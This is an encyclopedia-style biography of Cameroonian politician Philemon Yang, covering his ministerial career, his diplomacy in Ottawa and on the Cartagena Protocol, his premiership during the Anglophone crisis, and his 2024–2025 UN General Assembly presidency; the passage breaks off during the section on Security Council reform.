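# Philemon Yang: Cameroonian diplomat, Prime Minister and President of the 79th UN General Assembly

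## Education, first government posts and twenty years in Canada (1947–2009)

Philemon Yang (born 14 June 1947) is a Cameroonian diplomat and politician who trained as a magistrate. He worked in Ottawa for twenty years before becoming Prime Minister of Cameroon in 2009, at the age of 62. He held that office until 2019. From September 2024 to September 2025 he was President of the United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly created two new bodies on artificial intelligence during that year.

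### Cameroon and Yang's education

After the First World War, Britain and France divided the German colony of Kamerun. After the Second, both parts became UN trust territories, which the two powers governed under UN supervision. Yang was born in the British part, at Jikejem-Oku in what is now the North-West Region. The French part became independent in 1960, and a year later the southern part of the British territory voted to join it. The combined country does most of its official business in French. Yang belongs to its English-speaking minority, which makes up roughly a fifth of the population and lives mostly in two western regions that kept English common law.

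Cameroon has had two presidents since independence, Ahmadou Ahidjo until 1982 and Paul Biya since. The president appoints and dismisses the prime minister, ministers and ambassadors by decree. Yang received every government post he held from either Ahidjo or Biya.

He earned a law degree from the University of Yaoundé in 1972 and trained as a magistrate at the National School of Administration and Magistracy, the state school for senior civil servants and judges. The US Embassy Yaounde's *Cameroon* (2008), a leaked diplomatic cable about his career, also lists a diploma from the International Institute for Public Administration in Paris and practical training at the high court in Colmar, in eastern France. The United Nations' official biography, *His Excellency Mr. Philemon Yang*, says he then earned a master's degree in international law from the University of Ottawa and a Master of Business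 Administration from Century University in the United States. Neither source dates these two degrees, but he presumably earned the first while posted in Ottawa.

### Government posts, 1975–1984

Yang started work in January 1975 in the prosecutor's office at the Buea court of appeal, in the English-speaking South-West, according to the Grand Chancery of National Orders' *Mr. Philemon YANG*. On 30 June 1975, two weeks after he turned 28, Ahidjo appointed him vice-minister (also translated as deputy minister) of territorial administration, the ministry that oversees the governors and prefects who run the provinces. Biya became prime minister the same day, at 42, according to Moutila's *30 juin 1975* (2026).

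The sources disagree about Yang's next post. The Grand Chancery of National Orders, which administers Cameroon's state honours, says he became Minister of Livestock and Animal Industries in May 1978 and moved to Mines and Energy in November 1979. Yang became head of the Grand Chancery in 2020, so one would expect its account of his career to be accurate. But the United Nations says he stayed at territorial administration until 1979, with no livestock ministry in between. *Grand Chancellor of National Orders* (Emmanuel, 2020) agrees, and dates his promotion to mines and energy to 8 November 1979. The US Embassy in Yaounde called that his first cabinet post. Three sources therefore contradict the Grand Chancery, but short official biographies tend to copy one another, and they are more likely to omit eighteen months at a minor ministry than to invent them. The livestock post is probably real,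 though confirming it would require the decree.

The job of running the Ministry of Mines and Energy had grown because Cameroon began producing offshore oil in the late 1970s. Yang's biographers record no decision he made there or in his earlier ministries.

Yang left the government on 4 February 1984. Ahidjo had handed the presidency to Biya in November 1982, but the two had since fallen out, and Biya was replacing ministers he had inherited. That may be why Yang left, though none of the official accounts gives a reason. Biya appointed him ambassador to Canada on 23 October 1984.

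### Ottawa, 1984–2004

Yang's title changed from ambassador to high commissioner after Cameroon joined the Commonwealth in 1995, because Commonwealth countries send each other high commissioners instead of ambassadors. He held the same job without interruption until December 2004.

Much of Yang's work involved seeking Canadian aid for Cameroon at a time when Canadians had misgivings about human rights abuses and corruption there. When Canada committed to debt relief for poor countries in 2000, he and other African envoys welcomed the decision. Creditor countries were moving toward debt relief together at the time, so he probably had little influence on it.

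He also became dean of the diplomatic corps. The dean represents the foreign diplomats as a body at ceremonies and in dealings with the host government. The title normally goes to the longest-serving head of mission in a capital, so his twenty-year stay made him a likely choice. Accounts differ on how long he held it. The United Nations says 14 years, others say about ten, and the US Embassy Yaounde says "over ten years", which fits either. If he was still dean when he left, he would have started in 1990 by the longer figure and about 1994 by the shorter one. The difference may arise because Ottawa has several deans at once. The Office of Protocol of Canada's *List of regional deans* has one for the whole corps and others for regional groups, including the African missions, so the 14 years might include time as dean of the African envoys alone, though this is a guess.

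### The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety

Yang's best-documented work from his years in Canada is on the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty about genetically modified organisms. He led Cameroon's delegation in the negotiations from 1998. The protocol supplements the Convention on Biological Diversity, the 1992 UN treaty on conserving species and ecosystems. The convention's secretariat is in Montreal, a short trip from Ottawa.

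The Protocol regulates the movement of "living modified organisms" across borders. These are living things, seeds for instance, with a new combination of genetic material that someone has produced with modern biotechnology. The full text is in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000), and its core is a consent procedure for organisms that will go into the importing country's environment, such as seed for planting:

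- Before the first shipment, the exporting country must notify the importing country in writing, or make the exporter do so.
- The importing country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days from receiving it to decide.
- It can approve the import, with or without conditions, or refuse it. It can also extend the deadline or ask for more information, and the clock stops while it waits for an answer.
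- Silence does not count as consent.

A country may also refuse in order to avoid potential harm from an organism, even if scientists are uncertain how great that harm could be.

Much trade is exempt from this procedure. A lighter rule applies to crops that people will eat, feed to animals or process. A country that approves one for its own market must tell the others within 15 days through a shared database, the Biosafety Clearing-House, and the shipping documents must state that the cargo "may contain" modified organisms. The Protocol does not cover human medicines that other international agreements or organisations deal with.

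Governments fought over these exemptions, among other things. A first attempt to finish the treaty failed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. Richard Ballhorn, a Canadian foreign ministry official, later explained in the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2003) that Canada had blocked the compromise text on behalf of the Miami Group, six exporting countries that included the United States and Argentina. Most developing countries negotiated as the Like-Minded Group and opposed blanket exemptions. When the talks resumed in Montreal in January 2000, Canada again spoke for the exporters, so Yang was negotiating opposite the government to which he was accredited.

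On 25 January the delegates chose Yang to chair talks on one of the three core disputes, whether the Protocol would give way to other agreements, above all the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The dispute concerned draft articles 31, on the relationship with other treaties, and 22, on non-discrimination. The next day he reported limited progress, and only on article 31. Later that day his group proposed deleting both articles and moving their content into three paragraphs of the preamble, where it would guide how the treaty was read without adding an obligation. The Swiss delegate had suggested much the same for article 31 the day before, and the group was working from a paper by the meeting's president, the Colombian environment minister Juan Mayr. The European Union still saw a use for article 22, while Canada called the proposed preamble the absolute minimum its group could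 accept.

On 27 January Mayr added a second issue to Yang's brief, the clause on acting under scientific uncertainty, and made François Pythoud of Switzerland his co-chair. By the next plenary all the blocs had agreed in principle on a text for this clause, though one also proposed an alternative. There was still no deal on trade, and Yang asked the plenary for guidance. Mayr held private consultations on the open questions through the night, and the delegates adopted the Protocol in the early hours of 29 January.

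Three paragraphs of the final preamble address the subject. They state that trade and environment agreements should support each other, that the Protocol changes no rights or obligations under existing agreements, and that this does not make the Protocol subordinate to them. Yang's group found the form of the compromise, but the tension between the last two paragraphs left the dispute unresolved. Ballhorn concluded in 2003 that Canada could read the treaty as consistent with its WTO rights. In the same publication, Tewolde Egziabher of Ethiopia, who had led the Like-Minded Group, urged developing countries to base their safety rules firmly on precaution, which he said the Protocol allowed.

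In the decision that adopted the Protocol, the delegates also named Yang chair of its Intergovernmental Committee. This temporary body was set up to prepare the first meeting of the countries that joined the treaty. It could only make recommendations and would dissolve once that meeting took place. The treaty left much undecided, including what shipping documents had to contain, what would happen to a country that broke the rules and who would pay for damage.

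The committee first met in Montpellier in December 2000, with about 575 participants from 83 countries. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks day by day, described a friendly meeting in its *Summary report, 11–15 December 2000* (2000), and delegates spoke of a "Montpellier spirit". According to IISD's *First Meeting of the Intergovernmental Committee for the Cartegena Protocol (ICCP1)* (2000), Yang closed the meeting by joking, in biotechnology terms, that the process had moved from contained use to field trial.

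A second meeting followed in Nairobi in October 2001 and a third in The Hague in April 2002. The third took place only because ratification was slow. Yang told delegates that 16 of the required 50 countries had joined the treaty so far. The earlier good mood had gone by then, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–26 April 2002* (2002). Delegates could not agree whether members of a future compliance committee would serve as individuals or represent governments, or whether one country could bring a complaint against another. Colombia asked for the record to note that the committee kept putting off any real debate on liability. Campaign groups were blunter, regretting in the NGO Caucus' *NGO Statement Final Plenary Third Intergovernmental Conference on the Cartagena Protocol* (2002) that "no substantial progress was made this week". The committee did send thirteen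 recommendations forward, some with disputed wording still in square brackets.

Yang defended the result in a 2003 article for the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity. He wrote that the brackets were no reason for disappointment, because they showed that the committee had made considerable progress even on very sensitive questions. He also had "little doubt" that its work had given many countries the confidence to ratify. Ratifications did speed up, and the Protocol came into force on 11 September 2003, but he offered no evidence that the committee was the cause. His claim of progress has held up better, since the parties set up both a compliance committee and a working group on liability when they met in Kuala Lumpur in February 2004. Yang's committee had struggled with both subjects.

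### At the Presidency, 2004–2009

Biya won another term in October 2004, and on 8 December he brought Yang home as deputy secretary general at the Presidency, with the rank of minister. The secretariat general prepares the president's decisions and passes his instructions to the ministries. Its senior staff can have more influence than the ministers. For example, when Cameroonians were waiting for a new cabinet in June 2026, camer.be's *Ngoh Ngoh et Mvondo Ayolo* (2026) described two of Biya's aides at the Presidency as discreetly shaping it.

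Yang belonged to Biya's party, the Cameroon People's Democratic Movement, and the US Embassy in Yaounde described membership as an unwritten requirement for senior officials. He campaigned for the government's anti-corruption policies in 2006 and 2007, and for the party in the 2007 municipal and legislative elections in his native North-West. From 2008 he also chaired the board of the state airline, Cameroon Airlines Corporation. The American diplomats still counted him among the "old school" technocrats, guided more by civil-service habits than by party ideology, and praised his professionalism. They found him easy to deal with, though, and cited nothing specific he had done at the Presidency.

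In September 2008, many people reportedly expected Yang to rise further, perhaps to prime minister. Biya gave him that post on 30 June 2009, thirty-four years to the day after Yang first joined the government.

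## Prime Minister of Cameroon, 2009–2019

### The powers of the office

Yang became head of government, but Cameroon's president keeps most of the powers that title suggests. Under Article 10 of the constitution, as reproduced by ICT Policy Africa, the president appoints and dismisses the prime minister and defines his duties. The president also chairs the Council of Ministers, where the cabinet meets, and sets the national policy that the government carries out. The prime minister directs that work and enforces the laws. He can also issue decrees and orders and fill civil service posts, except where those powers are reserved for the president.

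Officially, the prime minister also proposes the other ministers. But the president sometimes names the whole cabinet along with the prime minister, so he cannot always have consulted the prime minister first, according to *Executive power in the context of semi-presidentialism*, a chapter from a book on Cameroon's constitution. The chapter calls the post "largely ceremonial". It adds that the defence ministry belongs to the Presidency, and that the defence minister, who coordinates the forces of law and order, takes his instructions from the president. Yang therefore had little say over soldiers and gendarmes when the Anglophone crisis began.

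The National Assembly can force the prime minister to offer the government's resignation by passing a motion of censure. According to the constitutional text at the Constitute Project, one-third of the members must sign the motion and two-thirds must vote for it. The president may then reappoint the prime minister. Biya's party also had an overwhelming majority in the Assembly, so Yang's job depended on Biya.

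Every prime minister since 1996 has come from the English-speaking minority. Many Anglophones take little comfort from this because they believe the post has no real power. *Cameroon’s Anglophone Crisis at the Crossroads* (2017), by the International Crisis Group, which researches conflicts and how to prevent them, found that they were partly right. It said that the secretary general at the Presidency does the prime minister's job in practice, and that ministers show the prime minister little respect. If so, Yang left the more powerful of the two offices when he was promoted from deputy secretary general to prime minister.

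Yang's administrative work included issuing a circular in 2018 that set conditions and procedures for officials to follow, after the Presidency sent reports on how they accounted for money on official trips abroad.

### The 2009 reshuffle

Yang replaced Ephraïm Inoni, who had been prime minister since 8 December 2004, according to Recorderline (2009). Biya had brought Yang home from Ottawa that same day in 2004. AE Africa's *Biya Ousts Prime Minister* described Inoni's dismissal as an effort to placate people angry about rising prices and corruption. Analysts were not very surprised, since Inoni had held the post for several years and accusations of corruption against the government had become more frequent.

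Biya also had to prepare for the 2011 election. In 2008, Cameroonians had rioted over the cost of living and his plan to abolish the two-term limit for presidents. The security forces put down the riots violently, and parliament abolished the limit, which left him free to stand again.

The reshuffle was the biggest since 2004. Biya brought in new ministers, including one for defence, moved others and abolished six portfolios. The opposition had hoped he would cut 30 ministerial posts and complained that more than 60 ministers remained. This was in effect a complaint about Biya, who decides how many ministries there are. Many Cameroonians believe he keeps creating and splitting ministries to reward supporters.

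### The government's programme and the Eseka inquiry

Yang's responsibility for the government's economic record is hard to judge. He presented the government's programme to the National Assembly during each year's budget session, as in his speech of 28 November 2017, *Government’s Economic, Financial, Social and Cultural Programme for the 2018 Financial Year*. But the policy was Biya's, and Yang's office even arranged its published summary of achievements around the president's seven-year term, 2011 to 2018.

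On 21 October 2016 a train derailed at Eseka, on the line between Yaoundé and Douala. Four days later Biya set up a commission of inquiry under Yang and gave it one month to report, according to Cameroon Tribune's *Eseka Train Catastrophe*.

Biya published the findings on 23 May 2017, almost six months after that deadline. The commission held Camrail, the French group Bolloré's subsidiary that ran the railway, mainly responsible for a derailment that killed at least 79 people and injured 600. According to Stopblablacam's (2017) summary of the findings, the brakes had failed, the train was going too fast, and Camrail had overloaded it despite the driver's reservations. Biya called for sanctions against those responsible and released one billion CFA francs (about €1.5 million) for victims and their families.

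Yang thus led the investigation, while Biya decided when to publish its findings and how to act on them. Either man could have been responsible for the delay. A commission led by the head of government was also poorly placed to judge any failings by the state.

### The strikes of 2016

Ten days before the derailment, lawyers had gone on strike in Bamenda, the main city of Yang's native North-West. Their complaints went back to the way the two Cameroons united. From 1961 to 1972 the country was a federation of an English-speaking and a French-speaking state. Ahidjo ended it with a national referendum, which many Anglophones still consider illegal because the 1961 constitution allowed only parliament to amend it. They also feel shut out of government. In 2017 only one of the 36 ministers who ran a ministry was Anglophone.

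The lawyers' first demands were narrower. They wanted an English translation of the business law that Cameroon shares with other, mostly French-speaking, African countries, and they wanted the government to stop sending judges to their courts who understood neither English nor the common law. The justice ministry ignored them. By 8 November, when gendarmes violently broke up a peaceful march in Bamenda, the lawyers were also asking for the federation to be restored.

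Six teachers' unions had meanwhile given notice of a strike over eleven grievances. They objected to teachers who spoke poor English and to the shortage of staff in English-speaking technical schools.

Paul Ghogomu Mingo, the head of Yang's private office, gave the fullest official account of what Yang did next in a press statement that appears in Cameroon Tribune's *English Education Subsystem* (2017). Biya instructed Yang to open talks, and on 8 November Yang signed an order creating a committee on the problems of all teachers in Cameroon. The English-speaking unions boycotted its first meeting ten days later and began their strike on 21 November. Police and soldiers broke up the teachers' rally, and Cameroon's human rights commission found that at least two people had died of gunshot wounds.

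### Yang's first mission to Bamenda

Yang then went to Bamenda on 25 and 26 November and met separately with chiefs, clergy, politicians, lawyers and teachers. *Anglophone Marginalisation*, on a blog by soloamabo (2016), contains the lawyers' and teachers' own reports of the meetings. The reports are partisan, but they date from the same two days and include much that is favourable to Yang.

The lawyers spent over two hours with Yang and found him courteous. He agreed there was an Anglophone problem and disowned a minister, Paul Atanga Nji, whose remarks had angered them. He said he personally thought a separate bar association for common-law lawyers was a brilliant idea. He promised a statement within a week on the ill-treatment of lawyers. He told them that neither he nor any other minister was competent to discuss federalism. The lawyers' leader thought Yang had done well "as a politician",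 but the lawyers kept the strike going until the government acted.

The teachers also found Yang "very nice". He seemed to grant them everything and asked for a list of priorities with deadlines. His envoys then pressed them for hours to suspend the strike, and one envoy said they should do so to save the prime minister. The teachers answered that they knew Yang was powerless, and that they would lose out if they stopped and his superiors then rejected their demands.

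Ghogomu gave a different account, saying the unions had agreed to suspend the strike if the government met at least one of their eleven demands by 30 November and created a committee for English-speaking teachers. The teachers' report describes only the first day, so the unions might have agreed to this on the second. But the blog still reported no concrete result on 26 November, and the strike continued.

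The International Crisis Group considered the mission a failure. It wrote that Yang had arrived without concrete proposals, perhaps expecting that his presence and a promise of dialogue would be enough. It also blamed other senior Anglophones, who were telling the media in Yaoundé that there was no Anglophone problem while Yang was acknowledging one in Bamenda.

### The committee and the violence of 8 December

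The new committee was formed on 29 November, with Ghogomu as chair. Biya meanwhile ordered the recruitment of 1,000 science and technical teachers and a subsidy of 2 billion CFA francs (about €3 million) for private and church schools. The government said these measures met two of the eleven demands, but the unions replied that those two were not the main ones.

By early December, Yang was publicly calling federalism "unacceptable" and urging children to go back to school, according to Africanews (2016). He had told the lawyers that he could not discuss federalism, so he was presumably stating Biya's position.

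On 8 December he was back in Bamenda for what the ruling party presented as a peace rally, but protesters blocked it. In Amnesty International's *Excessive force that led to deaths of protesters must be urgently investigated* (2016), witnesses describe security forces firing live rounds and tear gas at people throwing stones. The police also fired tear gas into the main market, where nobody was protesting. Protesters burned down a police station. Yang and other officials had to hide in the governor's residence all day.

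The government counted two dead, while VOA's *Violence Hits Cameroon Over English vs. French* (2016) reported that residents and media outlets said at least seven had died. The International Crisis Group later reported four deaths, citing the state's human rights commission, and that is probably the most reliable count. Holding a party rally during the strikes was a serious misjudgement. Yang attended the rally, though he may not have chosen to hold it.

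### Why the talks failed

The talks resumed in Bamenda on 27 December. The unions asked for more committee members from the South-West, and the committee agreed. The unions also asked for the release of everyone the police had arrested. The committee said it had no power over the courts, and the unions walked out.

The unions and the government met again on 12 January 2017 and nearly reached agreement. The list of demands had grown to 25 by the International Crisis Group's count, and the government said it was ready to meet 21 of them, all about education. The unions then refused to call off the strike without the release of the prisoners and a return to federation. Ghogomu told them that Biya had ruled out any change to the form of the state and closed the session.

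The government concluded that the unions' list of demands kept growing because they had been working towards secession all along. The strikers said it grew because they did not trust the government to keep its promises and saw federalism as a guarantee. One of their leaders said that repression had pushed the public to demand more. Riots had also broken out in Bamenda on 13 January. Some witnesses told the International Crisis Group that security forces had shot at motorcycle taxi drivers at point-blank range, while others blamed radicals for bringing secession into the talks.

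Both explanations may be partly true, but Yang's negotiators could not have met the last two demands. Only Biya could discuss federalism, and he had refused. Biya also had the power to free the prisoners, as he showed later that year. Yang bears some responsibility for the distrust, because he formed the committee, whose four ministers were all Francophones.

### Arrests and the internet shutdown

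By then the lawyers and teachers had united in the Cameroon Anglophone Civil Society Consortium. On 14 January the Consortium called a two-day "ghost town", a general strike in which people stay at home and businesses close. On 17 January the Minister of Territorial Administration banned the Consortium and a secessionist group, the Southern Cameroons National Council. Police arrested the Consortium's president, Felix Agbor-Balla, and its secretary general, Fontem Neba. The government's spokesman suggested that the two were secretly working for the secessionists, according to African Arguments' *Anglophone activists call for month of “ghost towns”* (2017). Both faced eight counts before a military court, although they had signed statements calling for non-violent protests, according to Amnesty International's *Release of Anglophone leaders a relief but others still languish in prison*.

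The government had the internet cut off in both regions the same day. The shutdown affected about 20 per cent of Cameroon's population and was the longest in Africa up to that time, according to Internet Without Borders (2017). Amara's *North West & South West Regions* (2017) reports that officials said "extremists" had used the strike to spread damaging information online. Biya ordered the connection restored on 20 April, after 92 days. That suggests the shutdown was his decision too, although the public record does not establish who first ordered it.

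Biya also made the concessions of early 2017. In January he created a commission on bilingualism and multiculturalism, which could make recommendations but not impose penalties. In March his justice minister announced common-law benches at the Supreme Court and more English-speaking magistrates. Anglophone activists called these measures too little, too late.

Yang's task was to persuade people to end the strike. On 10 March he spoke to large crowds in Nkambe and in Kumbo, which is in his home division of Bui. Nnana (2017) reports in *Anglophone Crisis* that he told them "myth" and lies had misled Anglophones. He said Biya had understood the teachers and lawyers, and that ghost towns were draining the economy. He quoted the Bible that there is a time for everything, and said it was time to call off the strike. This account appeared in the state newspaper Cameroon Tribune, under a headline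 claiming he had brought the population "back to reason". Schools stayed closed and the ghost towns continued.

### The turn to armed conflict

Small violent groups had begun to form in March. According to the International Crisis Group, arsonists burned dozens of market shops and about a dozen schools between January and June 2017 for staying open during the ghost towns. The Crisis Group mainly blamed the government's "denial, disregard, intimidation and repression" for worsening the crisis. In August it warned of a high risk of armed violence. On 30 August Biya dropped the charges against Agbor-Balla, Neba and some others, but many prisoners stayed in jail.

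On 1 October separatists symbolically declared the independence of the two regions, which they call Ambazonia. Security forces unlawfully shot dead more than 20 people during protests that day, according to Amnesty International's *Inmates ‘packed like sardines’ in overcrowded prisons following Anglophone protests* (2017), and at least 500 people were still in detention almost two weeks later. The International Crisis Group counted at least 40 dead between 28 September and 2 October, using cross-checked videos, a list of victims, interviews with families and a count of bodies at identifiable places. The communications minister reported ten deaths, while the two regional governors reported 17. The group's count deserves more trust because the official figures conflict.

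Biya then told Yang to send delegations of prominent Anglophones to both regions with a message of peace, according to Cameroon Tribune's *Situation in North West, South West* (2017). Yang covered the North-West himself from 15 October and received groups from all seven of its divisions. The Guardian Nigeria's *State violence in anglophone Cameroon 'may spark armed uprising'* reports that union leaders, bankers and other business people met him in Bamenda and proposed ways to end the crisis. He had heard many of their grievances there eleven months earlier.

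Armed separatists killed several soldiers and police officers in November, and Biya declared war on "these terrorists who seek secession", according to CIVICUS Monitor. By December the army was fighting the separatists around Mamfe, near the Nigerian border. The decision to go to war was Biya's, as head of the armed forces. Yang had spent a year asking people to wait for the government to act, and the war left him little to negotiate.

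In his last documented part in the crisis, Yang presented an 18-month relief plan on 20 June 2018 for people who had fled the fighting, with a budget of 12.7 billion CFA francs (about €19 million). The Presidency of the Republic of Cameroon (2018) credited the plan to Biya and put the number of displaced people at just under 75,000. Aid agencies had launched a plan the month before to help 160,000, according to the UN humanitarian office's *Humanitarian Bulletin Cameroon* (2018). The government's plan came to roughly €260 a person using the lower number, or about €120 using the higher one. Arab News' *84 soldiers, police killed in separatist clashes* (2018) valued the plan at $220 million, which is about ten times too high, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

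The conflict outlasted Yang's time in office. In March 2026 the International Crisis Group still expected the fighting to continue without meaningful negotiations, according to Investir au Cameroun's *International Crisis Group Urges EU and U.N. to Press Cameroon* (2026).

### Replacement and the appointments of 2020

Biya won another term in October 2018, but the opposition disputed the results. On 4 January 2019 he signed four decrees to reshuffle the government and made Joseph Dion Ngute prime minister, according to the Presidency of the Republic of Cameroon (2019). Ngute, an Anglophone like Yang, had been a minister at the Presidency since March 2018, according to Africanews' *Cameroon president appoints new Prime Minister* (2019).

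Yang was prime minister for nine years, six months and five days, longer than anyone else in Cameroon's history. Some accounts put his tenure at nine years and nine months, but that is inconsistent with the dates of his appointment and replacement.

In 2020, Biya made Yang Grand Chancellor of National Orders, which put him in charge of the state's honours and brought him back to the Presidency. That February, he also became chair of the African Union's Panel of Eminent Africans. According to the United Nations, the panel examines candidates for senior African Union posts, including commissioners. Yang still held both positions when he became President of the General Assembly.

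## Election to the UN presidency and the "unity in diversity" programme (2024–2025)

### What the President can do

Like the office of prime minister in Cameroon, the presidency of the General Assembly has a grand title but few powers. Under the United Nations' *Rules of procedure*, the President opens and closes the Assembly's full meetings, gives delegates the floor and rules on points of order. He can propose to shorten speeches or end a debate, but he "remains under the authority of the General Assembly". He cannot vote, but another member of his delegation votes in his place, so Cameroon kept its vote during Yang's year as President.

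The President serves for one session, about a year, and cannot renew the term. *The GA Handbook*, a Swiss guide for diplomats (Ruder, Nakano and Aeschlimann, 2017), concludes that the President has "very little formal power" and depends on moral authority and the ability to bring people together. He can hold debates and hearings, and invite governments to private talks.

He also appoints co-facilitators, the ambassadors who lead negotiations among member states. This is probably his most useful power, because whoever leads a negotiation has some influence over the resulting text. In October 2024, for example, Yang announced the co-facilitators for the UN Ocean Conference due in France the following June (United Nations, *Letter from President General Assembly on the Appointment of co-facilitators UNOC3*, 2024).

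### How Yang was chosen

The presidency rotates each year among five regional groups. Africa had held it for the 74th session, so its turn came again for the 79th. A group usually agrees on one candidate, whom the Assembly then elects by acclamation. If more than one candidate stands, a simple majority decides. The five permanent members of the Security Council cannot hold the post because they are always vice-presidents.

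Any real competition therefore tends to happen inside the African Group, and Cameroon started early. The Economic Community of Central African States endorsed it at a summit in the Republic of the Congo on 19 January 2022, almost two and a half years before the election. In *Acceptance speech by Ambassador Philemon Yang*, Yang (2024) thanked those countries and credited the choice of a single candidate to the African Group's "legendary discipline". He also called his election a great tribute to Biya, which was flattery, though he had needed Biya's government to nominate him.

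The Assembly asks candidates to publish a vision statement and answer questions from member states. Yang did so on 8 May 2024, in a session of nearly two and a half hours. It took place in the chamber of the Trusteeship Council, the UN body that had once supervised the territory where he was born. The public could send questions through an online form. Seah (2024), in *Remarks by Mr Mark Seah, Deputy Permanent Representative of Singapore*, asked for special attention to the constraints that small states face.

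Yang had no rival, so the dialogue was unlikely to change the result, but it put some of his commitments on record. He promised to be impartial and punctual, and to respect the usual regional balance when appointing co-facilitators and his own staff. In his written statement, he also promised parity between women and men.

The General Assembly elected Yang by acclamation on 6 June 2024. The rules require an election at least three months before the session opens, which gives the next President time to hire a team. Yang took the oath on 10 September, aged 77, and succeeded Dennis Francis of Trinidad and Tobago.

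### "Unity in diversity"

Yang's theme was "unity in diversity" for peace, sustainable development and human dignity. He explained it most fully in the *Vision and Mission Statement of Ambassador Philemon Yang*. He argued that no country can deal with today's crises alone, and that the Assembly is the one place where all states meet as equals to look for solutions. He compared it to a great drum that gives peoples a voice, and to the palaver tree, under which African communities talk until they reach common ground. After his election, he said that states in the Assembly "must debate, not fight".

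Yang thought the world already had the tools it needed. "What we lack is the political will to act," he wrote. He complained of mistrust and double standards, and said that states increasingly acted "à la carte" instead of following the UN Charter. The diagnosis is reasonable, but a President with no vote and a one-year term can do little about political will except ask for it, and most of his programme consisted of meetings.

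Much of that programme was not his own. Yang took eight areas of work from the member states, and said so:

- sustainable economic growth and development
- international peace and security
- the development of Africa
- human rights
- humanitarian aid
- justice and international law
- disarmament
- the fight against drugs, crime and terrorism

He also inherited negotiations and conferences, including talks on Security Council reform and a conference on financing for development.

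Yang personally emphasised multilingualism and gender equality. Multilingualism was in his vision statement from the start, and in *PGA Remarks at the Opening of the 79th Session* he linked it to Cameroon, which has two official languages and more than 250 national ones. He did not mention that a language dispute had helped start the conflict he had failed to calm as prime minister.

Gender equality became a priority for Yang later. In his vision statement, he mentioned women only when promising parity in appointments, and he did not mention them in his acceptance speech. In his opening speech, he promised that all his actions would take gender into account and urged governments to put more women in their delegations. According to the Order of Malta's *Briefing with Mr. Philémon Yang* (2025), by February 2025 he was listing gender equality first among three priorities, ahead of multilingualism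 and dialogue. He also re-established an advisory board on gender equality, with a focus on women's economic position. At the end of the session, he thanked the board for its advice but did not name any results of its work.

### The Pact for the Future

Yang's first test came on 22 September 2024, twelve days after he took office, when world leaders met in New York to adopt the Pact for the Future and its annexes on digital technology and on future generations. Governments had been negotiating the text since well before his election, so his job was to get it adopted at the meeting.

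The outcome was uncertain. According to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had brought three speeches: one for approval, one for rejection and one in case things were unclear. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, asked Yang to postpone the decision until states had agreed on the whole text, and said Russia and several allies would propose an amendment if Yang went ahead.

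The amendment would have added language against intervention in matters of national sovereignty. It also stressed that governments should come first in the UN's deliberations, an emphasis that the United Nations (2024) described as playing down the role of civil society and business. Vershinin complained that countries unhappy with the Pact had been denied further negotiations, according to DW.

Yang did not postpone. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, then moved that the Assembly not vote on the amendment. Mexico and Cameroon supported the motion, which passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria voted against it.

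The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) describes this as a vote on the amendment itself. ABC News and TASS, the Russian state news agency, report a vote on whether to set the amendment aside, and the UN's account fits theirs. The difference matters a little because some states may have wanted to protect a fragile deal without objecting to everything Russia proposed.

Yang then brought down his gavel to adopt the Pact. The official record lists it as adopted without a vote, and he later said that leaders had adopted it by consensus. That is correct in the UN's sense of the word, which requires only that nobody force a vote on the final text. Russia immediately distanced itself from the consensus, and 28 of the 193 member states had taken no part in the vote on the motion.

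Still, 143 votes was a large majority, and the African Group had done the most to secure it. Yang deserves some credit for refusing the delay, because the leaders had come to New York for a two-day summit and a postponement could have ended it without a result.

### Signature events and Palaver Tree Dialogues

In January 2025 Yang set out his plans for the rest of the session. Besides the meetings that the Assembly had ordered, he promised several "signature events" of his own. His closing speech, the United Nations' *PGA Remarks, Closing of the 79th Session* (2025), lists six:

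- an informal dialogue on protecting people's dignity in wartime, held with the International Committee of the Red Cross
- a hearing with the Inter-Parliamentary Union, which brings together national parliaments, on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030
- a meeting with the UN's Economic and Social Council on the control of small arms and light weapons
- an event with the International Labour Organization on ending child labour, including the use of child soldiers
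- a high-level debate on the future of peacekeeping in Africa
- a dialogue on the New Partnership with Africa, with a focus on digital technology

Yang had announced all six events in January and kept his promise to organise them. The last was less his own initiative than the others. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Yang (2025) listed a dialogue on commitments to Africa's development both among the session's mandated activities and among his signature events, and the two appear to be the same meeting.

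It is harder to say what the events achieved. In his closing speech, Yang named their subjects and partners but mentioned no agreement or new funding that resulted from them. The events may have drawn attention to neglected problems. Child labour and small arms get less attention than Gaza or Ukraine, and a President can at least schedule events about them.

He also followed up on the Pact. He met the co-facilitators of other negotiations and asked them to build its recommendations into their work, held a public meeting with civil society groups, and ran three informal dialogues on how governments could carry it out at home. Here too, he reported the meetings but cited no changes in national policy.

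The Palaver Tree Dialogues were the most personal part of the programme. In his vision statement, Yang had offered these informal conversations to member states and outside partners such as universities and campaign groups. By January they had become "restricted" meetings with member states only. That may have let diplomats speak more freely, but it also makes the talks hard for outsiders to judge. The dialogues covered multilingualism, the Assembly's role in peace and security, women in mediation and peace processes, and strengthening multilateralism.

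According to the United Nations' *Priorities of the 79th Session of the General Assembly*, the dialogue on multilingualism led several member states to support translations of the Pact into languages spoken in their countries. The Pact is now available in 33 languages, including 27 besides the UN's six official languages, in which it would have appeared anyway. The UN says the 33 versions cover the native languages of more than 3.5 billion people.

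### Security Council reform and the review of mandates

Yang took up two institutional problems that no President could have solved in a one-year term. The older one is the structure of the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a decision and no African state has a permanent seat. Changing the Council's membership requires an amendment to the UN Charter, which all five permanent members must ratify.

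The Pact had encouraged states to put forward "models", or detailed proposals for a new Council, and Yang pressed them to do so. He met every group in the negotiations. He met the African Union's Committee of Ten, the heads of state and government who speak for Africa on the issue, in Addis Ababa, and later gathered their ambassadors in New York. He sent his chief of staff to the committee's meetings in Sierra Leone and Zambia.

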